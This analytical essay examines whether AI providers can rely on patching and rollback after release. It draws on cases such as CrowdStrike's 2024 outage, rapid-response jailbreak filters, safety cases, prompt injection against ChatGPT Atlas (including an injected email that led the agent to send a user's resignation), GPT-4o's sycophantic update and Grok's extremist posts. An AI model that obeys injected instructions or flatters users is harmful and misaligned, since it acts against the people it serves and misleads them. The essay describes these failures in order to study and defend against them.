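Spotify faced a similar problem when its monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and it responded by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, found that the share of changes causing failures after release had become more volatile, with swings of up to three percentage points at many organisations against a benchmark of 4%. In DX's data, the industries that deliver most slowly report the highest software quality, which seems to conflict with DORA's claim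 that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

### CrowdStrike's fast lane

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. One kind was a new version of the program, which CrowdStrike put through automated and manual tests, then released to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

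The other type of update, Rapid Response Content, consisted of small configuration files that helped Falcon recognise new kinds of attack. These files went through an automated checker called the Content Validator, but they skipped the staged release, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out.

CrowdStrike sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the Falcon program since February. The definition for this kind of file listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. All the tests and the first four files had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepts anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. One of the July additions was the first to require a specific value there. The Content Validator was built to expect all 21 inputs and approved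 the addition, and Falcon then tried to read past the end of its list.

CrowdStrike had felt confident because the file type had passed a stress test in March and the earlier files had worked. But the new file used an input that none of the earlier ones had used, so their success was little evidence that it would work too. The company used to stress-test only the first set of instructions of each type, but it now tests every new set before deployment.

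A staged rollout would have limited the damage even without better tests, because the crash was immediate and hard to miss. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers and taken the same 78 minutes to react, the other 99% would have kept working. It has since started sending updates to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each one and rolling back the update if problems appear.

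CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which is much faster than most patches but was still far too slow for a fault that reached everyone at once. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike let some updates skip staged release because, while a defence against a new attack is being tried on a small test group, all the other customers go without it. An AI provider that wants to block a new jailbreak faces the same trade-off, and the temptation to skip stages is strongest for updates meant to make people safer.

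### Flaws that look like normal service

Firefox sends Mozilla a report when it crashes, and Mozilla's server groups similar reports and ranks them by frequency. Engineers can therefore learn of a common fault without any user complaining. But if a chatbot flatters someone, gives bad medical advice or explains how to make a poison, the server logs show a fluent answer delivered on time, which counts as a success unless someone examines what it said.

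Most of the practices above depend on a measurement that gets worse when the product does. The table shows where model behaviour provides one.

| Practice | What it needs | How it applies to model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | A way to tell right from wrong results | Useful for known jailbreaks and listed behaviours, but answers need a grader |
| Staged rollout | Failures that show up in a small group | Useful for garbled answers or a jump in refusals, weak for rare misuse |
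| A/B comparison | A measure that rises only if the product improves | Misleading when users like the flaw |
| Feature switch | A part that engineers can turn off separately | Useful for filters and tools, not for habits in the weights |
| Automatic rollback | A live measurement with a clear threshold | Useful for the same failures as a staged rollout |
| Error budget | Failures that are countable and tolerable in small numbers | Useful for mistaken refusals, not for catastrophic help |

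People tend to like praise, so a flattering model may do well in an A/B test even though flattery is a fault, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025. A larger trial would only have made the company more certain of the wrong answer. A provider can fix this by having graders score conversations for flattery, and a small sample would be enough because the behaviour is common. But somebody has to think of flattery as a possible fault first, just as CrowdStrike's engineers needed to anticipate a fault involving the 21st input.

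Dangerous compliance is hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful help in one conversation in a million. A trial covering 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, the provider needs about three million conversations, which a large company can collect quickly. It then has to find the roughly three harmful ones. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, someone will have to sort through about 3,000 false alarms. That is feasible, but much harder than receiving an automatic crash report.

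The calculation also assumes that the rate in the trial predicts the rate after full release. This is reasonable for crashes, which depend mostly on the machine, but jailbreaks depend on people looking for them. The first 1% of users may include no skilled attackers, or any who are there may need weeks to find a method that works before sharing it with thousands of others. A trial without incidents is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a payment page.

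Feature switches are also less useful for AI models. Mozilla could hold back one unfinished feature and ship the rest of Firefox. An AI provider can switch off web browsing or tighten a filter, but it can't switch off a model's tendency to flatter, because that isn't a separate component. The provider has to retrain the model, change the system prompt or roll back to an earlier version.

The automated tests carry over best to AI models. Just as Mozilla kept tests for recent breakages, a provider can save every jailbreak it learns of and try each one on every new model. Scoring is less exact, because a model can phrase the same refusal or dangerous answer in many ways. And if providers narrow their tests to known trouble spots, as Mozilla did, they are less likely than Mozilla to find out what they missed, because a missed browser fault often causes a crash that Mozilla hears about.

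Ordinary software also has flaws that can go unnoticed. A security hole is the closest equivalent of a jailbreak because it may have no visible effect until an attacker finds it. Rapid release doesn't necessarily create more security holes. Kula and colleagues cite a study of Firefox that found no higher rate of vulnerabilities on the faster schedule.

ING nevertheless tested for such flaws before release. Every release, from fast and slow teams alike, had to pass two checks by a central department: a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the software, and a security review of its code. Developers named security testing as a major cause of delay, and one complained that the bank's priorities were "effectively killing off agility". ING kept security testing as a condition of release even though it had automated its delivery process and most of its teams could send out a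 fix within weeks. Security flaws were the kind that ordinary monitoring was least likely to reveal.

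## Planning to repair safeguards after release

ING could make passing a penetration test a condition of release because its software was able to pass one. An AI provider that required its model to resist every jailbreak could not release it, because no known defence stops them all. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore plan to write patches after release, and count their ability to do so quickly as one of their safeguards.

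Developers have good reason to expect that safeguards will need repair after release. Full resistance to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that people have broken leading defences for language models within hours of their release. It also cites computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers brought little progress against images designed to fool a classifier. A filter that is never updated does especially badly against attacks it hasn't seen. In tests reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the open filter LlamaGuard-8B caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the attacks from three families of jailbreak.

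This argument rules out perfection as a standard but leaves open how far below perfection a provider may go. A filter that takes an expert 50 hours to break and one that takes five minutes are both imperfect, but a company can keep up with new jailbreaks only if they arrive slowly enough. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past an early version of the company's filters on the first of eight questions in a public challenge. Only four of them answered all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average.

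### Blocking an attack after seeing it once

Rapid response means watching for new jailbreaks after release and quickly updating safeguards to block them and their variants. Anthropic's practice of training filters on variations of a known jailbreak comes from Peng and colleagues. In their version, a language model summarises the trick behind one successful jailbreak, then writes about 1,000 prompts that use the same trick to make different harmful requests. The training data also includes harmless conversations, so the filter doesn't learn to block everything.

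Much of the filter's effectiveness comes from the imitations. When the researchers retrained it on copies of the original example alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts at imitation for each type of attack, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger language model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently.

The benchmark covered six types of attack. Some disguised a harmful request inside another task or a code, some led the model towards it over several turns, and some used a second AI to keep rewording the request until it worked. The researchers ran them against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each behind the same input filter, and compared five ways of responding:

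- retraining the filter
- writing rules that match suspicious text
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the filter similar attacks each time it makes a decision
- adding protective wording to the user's prompt

Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for further attacks of the same type and by 93.6% for altered versions. Text-matching rules worked well against the original attacks, but their effectiveness fell more against altered versions. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, although Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because its training data included conversations from the same collection as the test.

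An average success rate of 1.3% is low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and account monitoring might catch the attacker first, but a retrained filter still needs other safeguards behind it.

The benchmark also leaves out two of the hardest parts of the problem. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas real attackers would probe the new filter for whatever it missed. They also assumed the provider could recognise a harmful answer at some point after sending it. The 99.6% therefore measures how well a provider can repair a flaw it already knows about.

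### Faster repairs since 2024

Anthropic ran a more realistic test before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It split about 16,000 prompts that human attackers had written during earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half, and trained a filter on imitations of the older half. With the new filter, the success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The filter had to cope with changes in human tactics, but the attackers had written the newer prompts against the old filter, so the test still doesn't show what happens once attackers start working on the new one.

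The new filter took 30 to 40 minutes to build and an hour or two to evaluate, but putting it into service could then take days. The patch also increased the share of harmless questions that the filter blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic expected to reduce that share by training on more harmless biology.

More recent work has automated much of the process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor Technologies sells to other businesses. Sangfor's staff used to find each new threat, label examples, retrain the filter and redeploy it by hand. Each update took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and staff could handle three or four new threats a month. Since April 2026, a group of AI agents has done most of the work. An update now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about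 two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

Each update uses about 4,000 artificial examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are about that subject too. The filter therefore has to learn the difference between promoting gambling and discouraging it, and can't just block the topic. This addresses the side effect that Anthropic saw with biology.

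However, Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it can start. For new jailbreak techniques, staff collect these from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable. For new harmful subjects, software groups unusual conversations and alerts staff once a group reaches 30. The 16 to 24 hours appear to begin when staff confirm the threat. A company may be able to wait for 30 conversations about gambling, but 30 about nerve agents would be a disaster if they came from real users.

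*GuardrailAgent* (2026) goes further by automating the updates. Its software periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to the filter's reference material. This should help against published jailbreaks, but it is less likely to help against those their discoverers keep secret.

Most of this progress shortens the time between recognising a flaw and correcting it, but a flaw can go unrecognised for far longer. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months.

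### When a fast repair is still too late

Peng and colleagues write that rapid response can prevent serious misuse under three conditions. The provider must find a jailbreak before malicious users get much out of it, and must update its safeguards soon afterwards. Each failure must also do little enough harm that the provider has time to act before the harm adds up.

Providers can improve their chances of early detection by paying for reports. Early detection is also more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of attackers. Attackers may also reveal a new jailbreak by first testing it on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word. The provider could notice this and block the method before the attacker asks for anything dangerous. A careful attacker who knew that the provider was watching might skip this test.

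How much harm a failure causes depends mainly on how long the attacker needs the model. A patch in the second week could end a weapons project that requires months of questions and corrections, but if one long answer is enough, even a patch the next morning comes too late to stop that attacker.

Anthropic bases its case for Opus 4 on the slower scenario. After consulting outside experts, it assumed that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a short session and then carry it out without the model. It provisionally left such short interactions out of its main analysis, but argues that its filters reduce that danger too. Whether rapid response is an adequate defence against biological weapons depends heavily on whether attackers need such prolonged help, and experiments with jailbreaks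 can't settle that.

### A safety case that includes future patches

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary company whose model could help amateurs cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The researchers, from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, count future repairs as part of the protection and specify what the company would have to show before relying on them.

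First, the company hires people to attack its safeguards and records how many harmful requests they get answered for each hour they spend. It then estimates the yearly risk with this formula:

risk = *a*·*D*·∫ *p*(*t*)·*f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the harm in a year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how likely an attempt is to last for time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The integral adds up the chance of success over attempts of every length.

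Safeguards reduce the risk by using up the attacker's time. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests, and safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, the time spent getting round them. Suppose a project takes 40 requests at two a day, or 20 days, and jailbreaking adds another 30. If one attempt in ten lasts at least 20 days but only one in 50 lasts at least 50, the safeguards stop 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have reached 40 requests.

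The company compares this risk with the risk if it had never released the model, and the difference has to stay below a threshold. If the difference is above the threshold before launch, the company doesn't release the model. After launch, the attackers keep working for months and also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks others have found. The company retrains both the model and its filters every 24 hours on what they find. If the forecast shows the risk rising above the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

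Daily updates look feasible for filters, given the times that Anthropic and Sangfor report, but much harder for the model itself because retraining has side effects.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say a real company should use its own cautious estimate of how long it would take to react. Whatever the period, it raises the standard for launch. The risk has to be acceptable on the first day and stay acceptable for as long as the company would need to respond, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

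Suppose, to simplify, that the threshold is 100 units of risk and that a collapse of the safeguards would add 2 units a day. A company that needs 30 days to react can launch only if its risk is at most 40, because 40 + 2 × 30 = 100. One that needs seven days can launch with a risk of up to 86. Faster repair therefore justifies weaker safeguards at launch, but only if the company can actually make the repair in seven days. If it launches at 86 and takes 30 days, the risk reaches 146. Safety now depends as much on the repair time as on the strength of the filter, so the company needs evidence for both before release.

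To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated amateurs starting projects at random times. They then introduced a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer almost any harmful request, and assumed that no safeguard worked from then on. Because the projects took a long time, the risk rose gradually and crossed the threshold after three months. Under these assumptions, a response within one month would come well before the risk crossed the threshold.

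The simulation assumes that a universal jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the harm. That seems optimistic, because a famous jailbreak might attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If this doubled the daily rise in risk in the simplified example from 2 units to 4, the risk would grow by 120 units in 30 days, and a company that takes that long to respond couldn't launch at all.

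The company in the safety case doesn't strictly need to find a patch, because it can always restrict access to the model, which is technically easy when the model is hosted. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026 when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. It is less certain that a company would suspend a profitable product based on its own risk forecast, without being ordered to.

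Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards fast enough to prevent harms that need only a few requests, and they leave those harms for future work. They also describe their risk model as a toy with very uncertain inputs.

### Testing the repairs before they are needed

An ordinary red-teaming exercise can make daily patching look less useful than it is. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning could use it on every question in the evaluation before the next update. A real amateur might benefit from only a few answers a day, since the rest of the project happens away from the computer, and would lose the jailbreak when it was patched the next day.

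In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues suggest updating the safeguards during the exercise every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. They use three requests as an example, reasoning that amateurs wouldn't benefit from more than three answers in a day. The result is reliable only if that limit is realistic. If a real attacker could ask 40 useful questions in an afternoon and save the answers, the exercise would cut the attacker off after three and make the patch look much more effective than it is.

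The appendix also addresses the opposite problem, that testers may find too few jailbreaks to give the company much practice at patching. When someone does find one, the company can make many variations of it, give each to a different tester, and see how far each tester gets before the updated safeguards block the method. This turns one discovery into many trials, so a lucky or unlucky result has less effect on the estimate.

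The safety case offers less support for the claim that the company will react within a month, citing only the company's policy of doing so. Elsewhere, Clymer and colleagues recommend practice drills before release, which would provide better evidence. A drill that begins when a tester reports a jailbreak measures how quickly the company can repair a flaw. If the tester uses the jailbreak without reporting it, the drill also measures how long the company takes to notice.

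Anthropic planned something similar, saying it would run its monitoring on participants in its jailbreak bounty, whose successes it can check, to see how well the monitoring detects users who get past the filters. Government testers in the US and UK have questioned Anthropic about its assumptions on rapid response and pointed out where it might need more evidence. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which shows why variants matter.

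### What Anthropic promises about weapons filters

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, its own rules required it to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic called the research by Peng and colleagues "an important part" of why it thought this feasible. It expected to fix many flaws within one to ten days by adjusting its filters. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, the fix could take weeks or months.

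Anthropic also forecast that effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available online for at most one day in every five to ten. That share depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If each lasts five days, a new one can appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days for the forecast to hold. If Anthropic cut the duration of each to two and a half days, twice as many could appear. Stronger filters before launch and faster patches after it are therefore partial substitutes, at least for this measure.

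Even if the forecast is right, it describes a delay more than a barrier. Someone who needs 40 answers and can use three a day would need a working jailbreak on 14 separate days, which would take roughly 70 to 140 days at the forecast rate. Many people would give up, and Anthropic adds that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. But someone who could use all 40 answers at once would need a working jailbreak on only one day.

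The forecast leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one long before its bounty hunters do, whom it pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It also said its Responsible Scaling Officer would take corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that seriously weakened its argument, about the same as the month in Clymer and colleagues' example.

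Anthropic's current rules still rely on later repair. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4. It also recommends that all leading developers make a strong case that their safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". The word "sustainably" presumably allows for patching, since a jailbreak that stops working after two days doesn't give an attacker sustained access. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

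Anthropic defended this approach most forcefully in June 2026, when the US government acted over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that recalling a model because of one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the same standard to every company. The company said it tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, then uses monitoring to detect and stop any that succeed. To make this possible, it requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which it says has real costs for its business.

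Anthropic had an interest in winning that argument, but it is right that no model could meet a standard of zero jailbreaks. It also didn't present monitoring as a replacement for earlier work. By its own account, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and in the final month it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. After the suspension, it trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

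Anthropic has since begun to rate cybersecurity jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to fix, using a draft severity scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. It can then raise the rating if no fix is likely soon. For the most severe cases, such as an attack under way on a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

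A provider can also use patching to remove excessive caution. Fable 5 launched with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a more precise filter that reduced these diversions by about 85%. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

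The ability to patch did bring this release forward, and Anthropic knew the filter was flawed. But while the flaw lasted, people with ordinary health questions got answers from a weaker model, which is much better than a terrorist getting good answers from a stronger one. A provider can use this approach only when a filter can recognise the dangerous subject and users can do without help on it for a while. The provider also has to test the looser filter as carefully as the original, because loosening it makes the model less restricted.

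### Agents that read hostile web pages

Rapid response is harder to rely on when a model acts for its user. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that can read web pages and email, click on links and fill in forms. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page or message in the hope that the agent will follow them. Fortune (2025) reported that around the browser's launch in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief listed rapid response systems among its protections, while users were already sharing examples of successful attacks.

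Several conditions for rapid response are weaker here. A single mistaken action by the agent, such as sending money or forwarding a private document, can do serious harm. Banning accounts is little help, because the victim is the one using the agent and the attacker doesn't need an OpenAI account. And the victim may not know anything has gone wrong until long after the agent has finished.

OpenAI responds by looking for the attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker writes a hidden instruction, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and improves the instruction before trying again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email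 that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist them, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users. In Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob's model, this kind of continued testing made early release safer. But the update came about two months after launch, and the agent was presumably vulnerable to these attacks until then.

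OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compares it to scams aimed at people, so it also tries to limit what a successful attack can do. Its agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it makes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI advises users to give the agent narrow instructions and to run it without logging in to their accounts whenever a task doesn't need one. For an agent that can spend money, these limits may matter more than how quickly OpenAI can patch it.

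## Hosted models that were released and then corrected

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each had to correct a hosted model in public, and their accounts show how much a provider's control over the model helps after something goes wrong. The most detailed account is of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on a Friday and began to roll back the following Monday.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

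GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI prepared the update. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It also wanted to make better use of user feedback, newer data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, agreeing with users far too readily. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

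OpenAI traces the problem partly to how it scored the model's answers during training. Several reward signals contribute to each score, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

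This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the feedback signal gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If its share falls to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

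The tests that could block the launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. OpenAI did its most intensive work, red-teaming and tests for severe harm, on frontier models and risky new products. A change to an existing model's personality presumably didn't qualify. The gap is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

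In one simple test, a tester could have shown the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared the two assessments.

The checks that OpenAI did run gave mostly good results. The model did well on the prepared test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B comparison seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

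OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a vague unease among its experts. It went with the measurements, mainly because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts.

The choice was less careless than it looks in hindsight, since a company that held back every update because someone disliked its tone would release very little. But the A/B comparison was weak evidence of whether the model had become more helpful or merely more agreeable. One of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings, so it should do well on that measure in either case. The testers were the only people in the process whose judgement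 didn't depend on what users enjoyed.

The release and repair took less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** It completed the rollout and began watching early usage and feedback.
- **Sunday, April 27:** It concluded that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and changed the system prompt late that night.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

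Some users therefore had the flawed model for about five days. OpenAI took roughly three days to notice the problem and two more to remove it, although the new system prompt had reduced the harm before the rollback began.

OpenAI noticed within three days what its A/B comparison had missed. In its first account, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up, which suggests that public complaints alerted it to the problem. Someone who receives one flattering answer may simply enjoy it, but people who compare their answers can see that the model praises everybody. Complaints worked well for detecting flattery because it was common, easy to recognise and slightly comic, so people wanted to share examples. Someone whose paranoid suspicions the model had confirmed would have been much less likely to complain.

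OpenAI has given no estimate of how many people the update harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in ten of them used the new version, and it led one in 10,000 of those to make a decision they regretted, it would have harmed 5,000 people. The real number could be far lower or higher. Rolling back the update couldn't reverse anything people had already done on the model's advice.

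### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's first explanation promised to revise its training and system prompts, to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions, and to offer users a choice of personalities. The longer account three days later set out changes to the launch process itself:

- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good.
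- It would give spot checks by its staff more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, and improve its test questions and A/B comparisons more generally.
- It would check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

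The promise about blocking launches matters most for the standard of testing. A tester's misgivings previously had to outweigh the quantitative results to stop a release, but under the new process they could be enough on their own. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but they can't detect the next fault that isn't on the company's list of things to test for, so it will still need to trust its testers' judgment.

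OpenAI also warned that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, and said it would keep fixing problems quickly. So although it had promised stricter checks before release, it still expected users to encounter some flaws before its evaluations caught them.

### Did the option of a rollback affect the decision?

The GPT-4o case shows that OpenAI had weak pre-release checks on the model's behaviour and could repair a mistake quickly, but not that the ability to make quick repairs caused the weak checks. OpenAI attributes its decision to launch to good A/B test results and doesn't mention the possibility of a rollback as a reason. A company that couldn't patch its models might trust the same misleading results and make the same mistake.

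Still, the option to remove the update later could have affected the decision without anyone mentioning it. Suppose that delaying the update for two weeks to investigate the testers' doubts would have done the company 14 units of harm, and that a sycophantic model does 10 units of harm a day. If the company can remove a bad update within five days, a mistaken launch does 50 units of harm, so launching is better if the chance of a serious flaw is below 28%. If a bad update had to stay in place until the next one, about ten weeks later, a mistaken launch would do 700 units of harm, and launching would be better only if the chance were below 2%.

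Testers who feel that something is slightly off might put the chance of a flaw at 10%. At those odds, launching is sensible if the company can roll back the update, but reckless otherwise. This example assumes, perhaps optimistically, that two weeks of investigation would find the flaw. The ability to roll back could influence the decision without anyone at the launch meeting mentioning it. People who update a product every ten weeks probably get used to treating each update as a small decision. OpenAI's account supports this to some extent, since it lists among its lessons that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

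The public account is compatible with both explanations. The minutes of that meeting might settle the question, or a comparison with how OpenAI behaves when it can't withdraw a model. The account fits claim B, that providers launch patchable models with more flaws, better than it fits claim A, that they test them less. OpenAI ran a fairly long list of checks on this update and launched it even though one of them produced a warning.

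### Grok and the instructions that came back

Three months later, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also broke a working product with an update. Its chatbot Grok replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed some "upstream" code, which runs before the model and helps determine what it receives. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a company statement saying that the change unexpectedly brought back a set of retired instructions. These affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and xAI said they led it to draw directly on existing posts, including extremist ones, as Storyboard18 reported in *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

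After an update, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, until roughly 3 pm the next day, when xAI stopped the bot's public replies, though people could still talk to it privately. xAI later removed retired code, reorganised the system around it and said it would publish the bot's new system prompt.

Sixteen hours is a long time for such a conspicuous fault to remain uncorrected. Grok was posting publicly under its own name, so anyone on X could see the failure. CrowdStrike, by comparison, withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. The late hour probably slowed xAI's response, since the update went live just before most of its staff would have gone to bed.

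Any tests xAI ran before the update didn't stop it, but a simple one might have. The company could have run a few hundred recent posts that mentioned Grok through the old and new versions of the system and had a classifier or a person compare the replies. A staged rollout would also have worked much better here than for the GPT-4o update, because xAI could have recognized praise for Hitler as a fault without measuring user satisfaction.

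xAI's first public response mentioned two repairs. The company was removing the offensive posts, and it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The second repair sounds like an output filter. If so, xAI either hadn't had an adequate one before or had one that failed, and it could have tested for that before the update.

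In the same response, xAI said that X's millions of users allowed it to identify problems quickly and update the model. The company came close to saying openly that users do part of the testing. But it said this on the day of the scandal, when it had good reason to present its situation as an advantage, so the statement is poor evidence of how xAI had decided what to test in the weeks before.

xAI and its owner, Musk, also gave different explanations of the cause. In its apology, xAI called the faulty code "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the underlying model that xAI trains before adapting it for products.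 He added in the post, which Maginative reproduced, that he expected the next foundation model to be much better.

Both explanations could be right. The retired instructions may have triggered the behaviour, and the training data may have made the model capable of it. Perhaps a different model, given the same instructions and extremist posts, would not have imitated the posts. If so, xAI removed the trigger within a day but would need a new foundation model to remove the tendency. The exposure time would be 16 hours for the first flaw and months for the second, and xAI could easily count only the first.

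### When a patch is the cause of the failure

The GPT-4o and Grok failures both began with a change to a product already in service. If the companies had been unable to change those systems, people would have kept using the earlier versions, which had neither problem. OpenAI's ability to patch GPT-4o let it end the sycophancy within five days, but it also made the sycophantic update possible.

This complicates claim C, that patching increases total harm. A fair comparison has to subtract the harm that patches cause from the harm they prevent. It also has to include the flaws that would have remained in the older versions, some of which later updates fixed without announcement. Those flaws are much harder to count.

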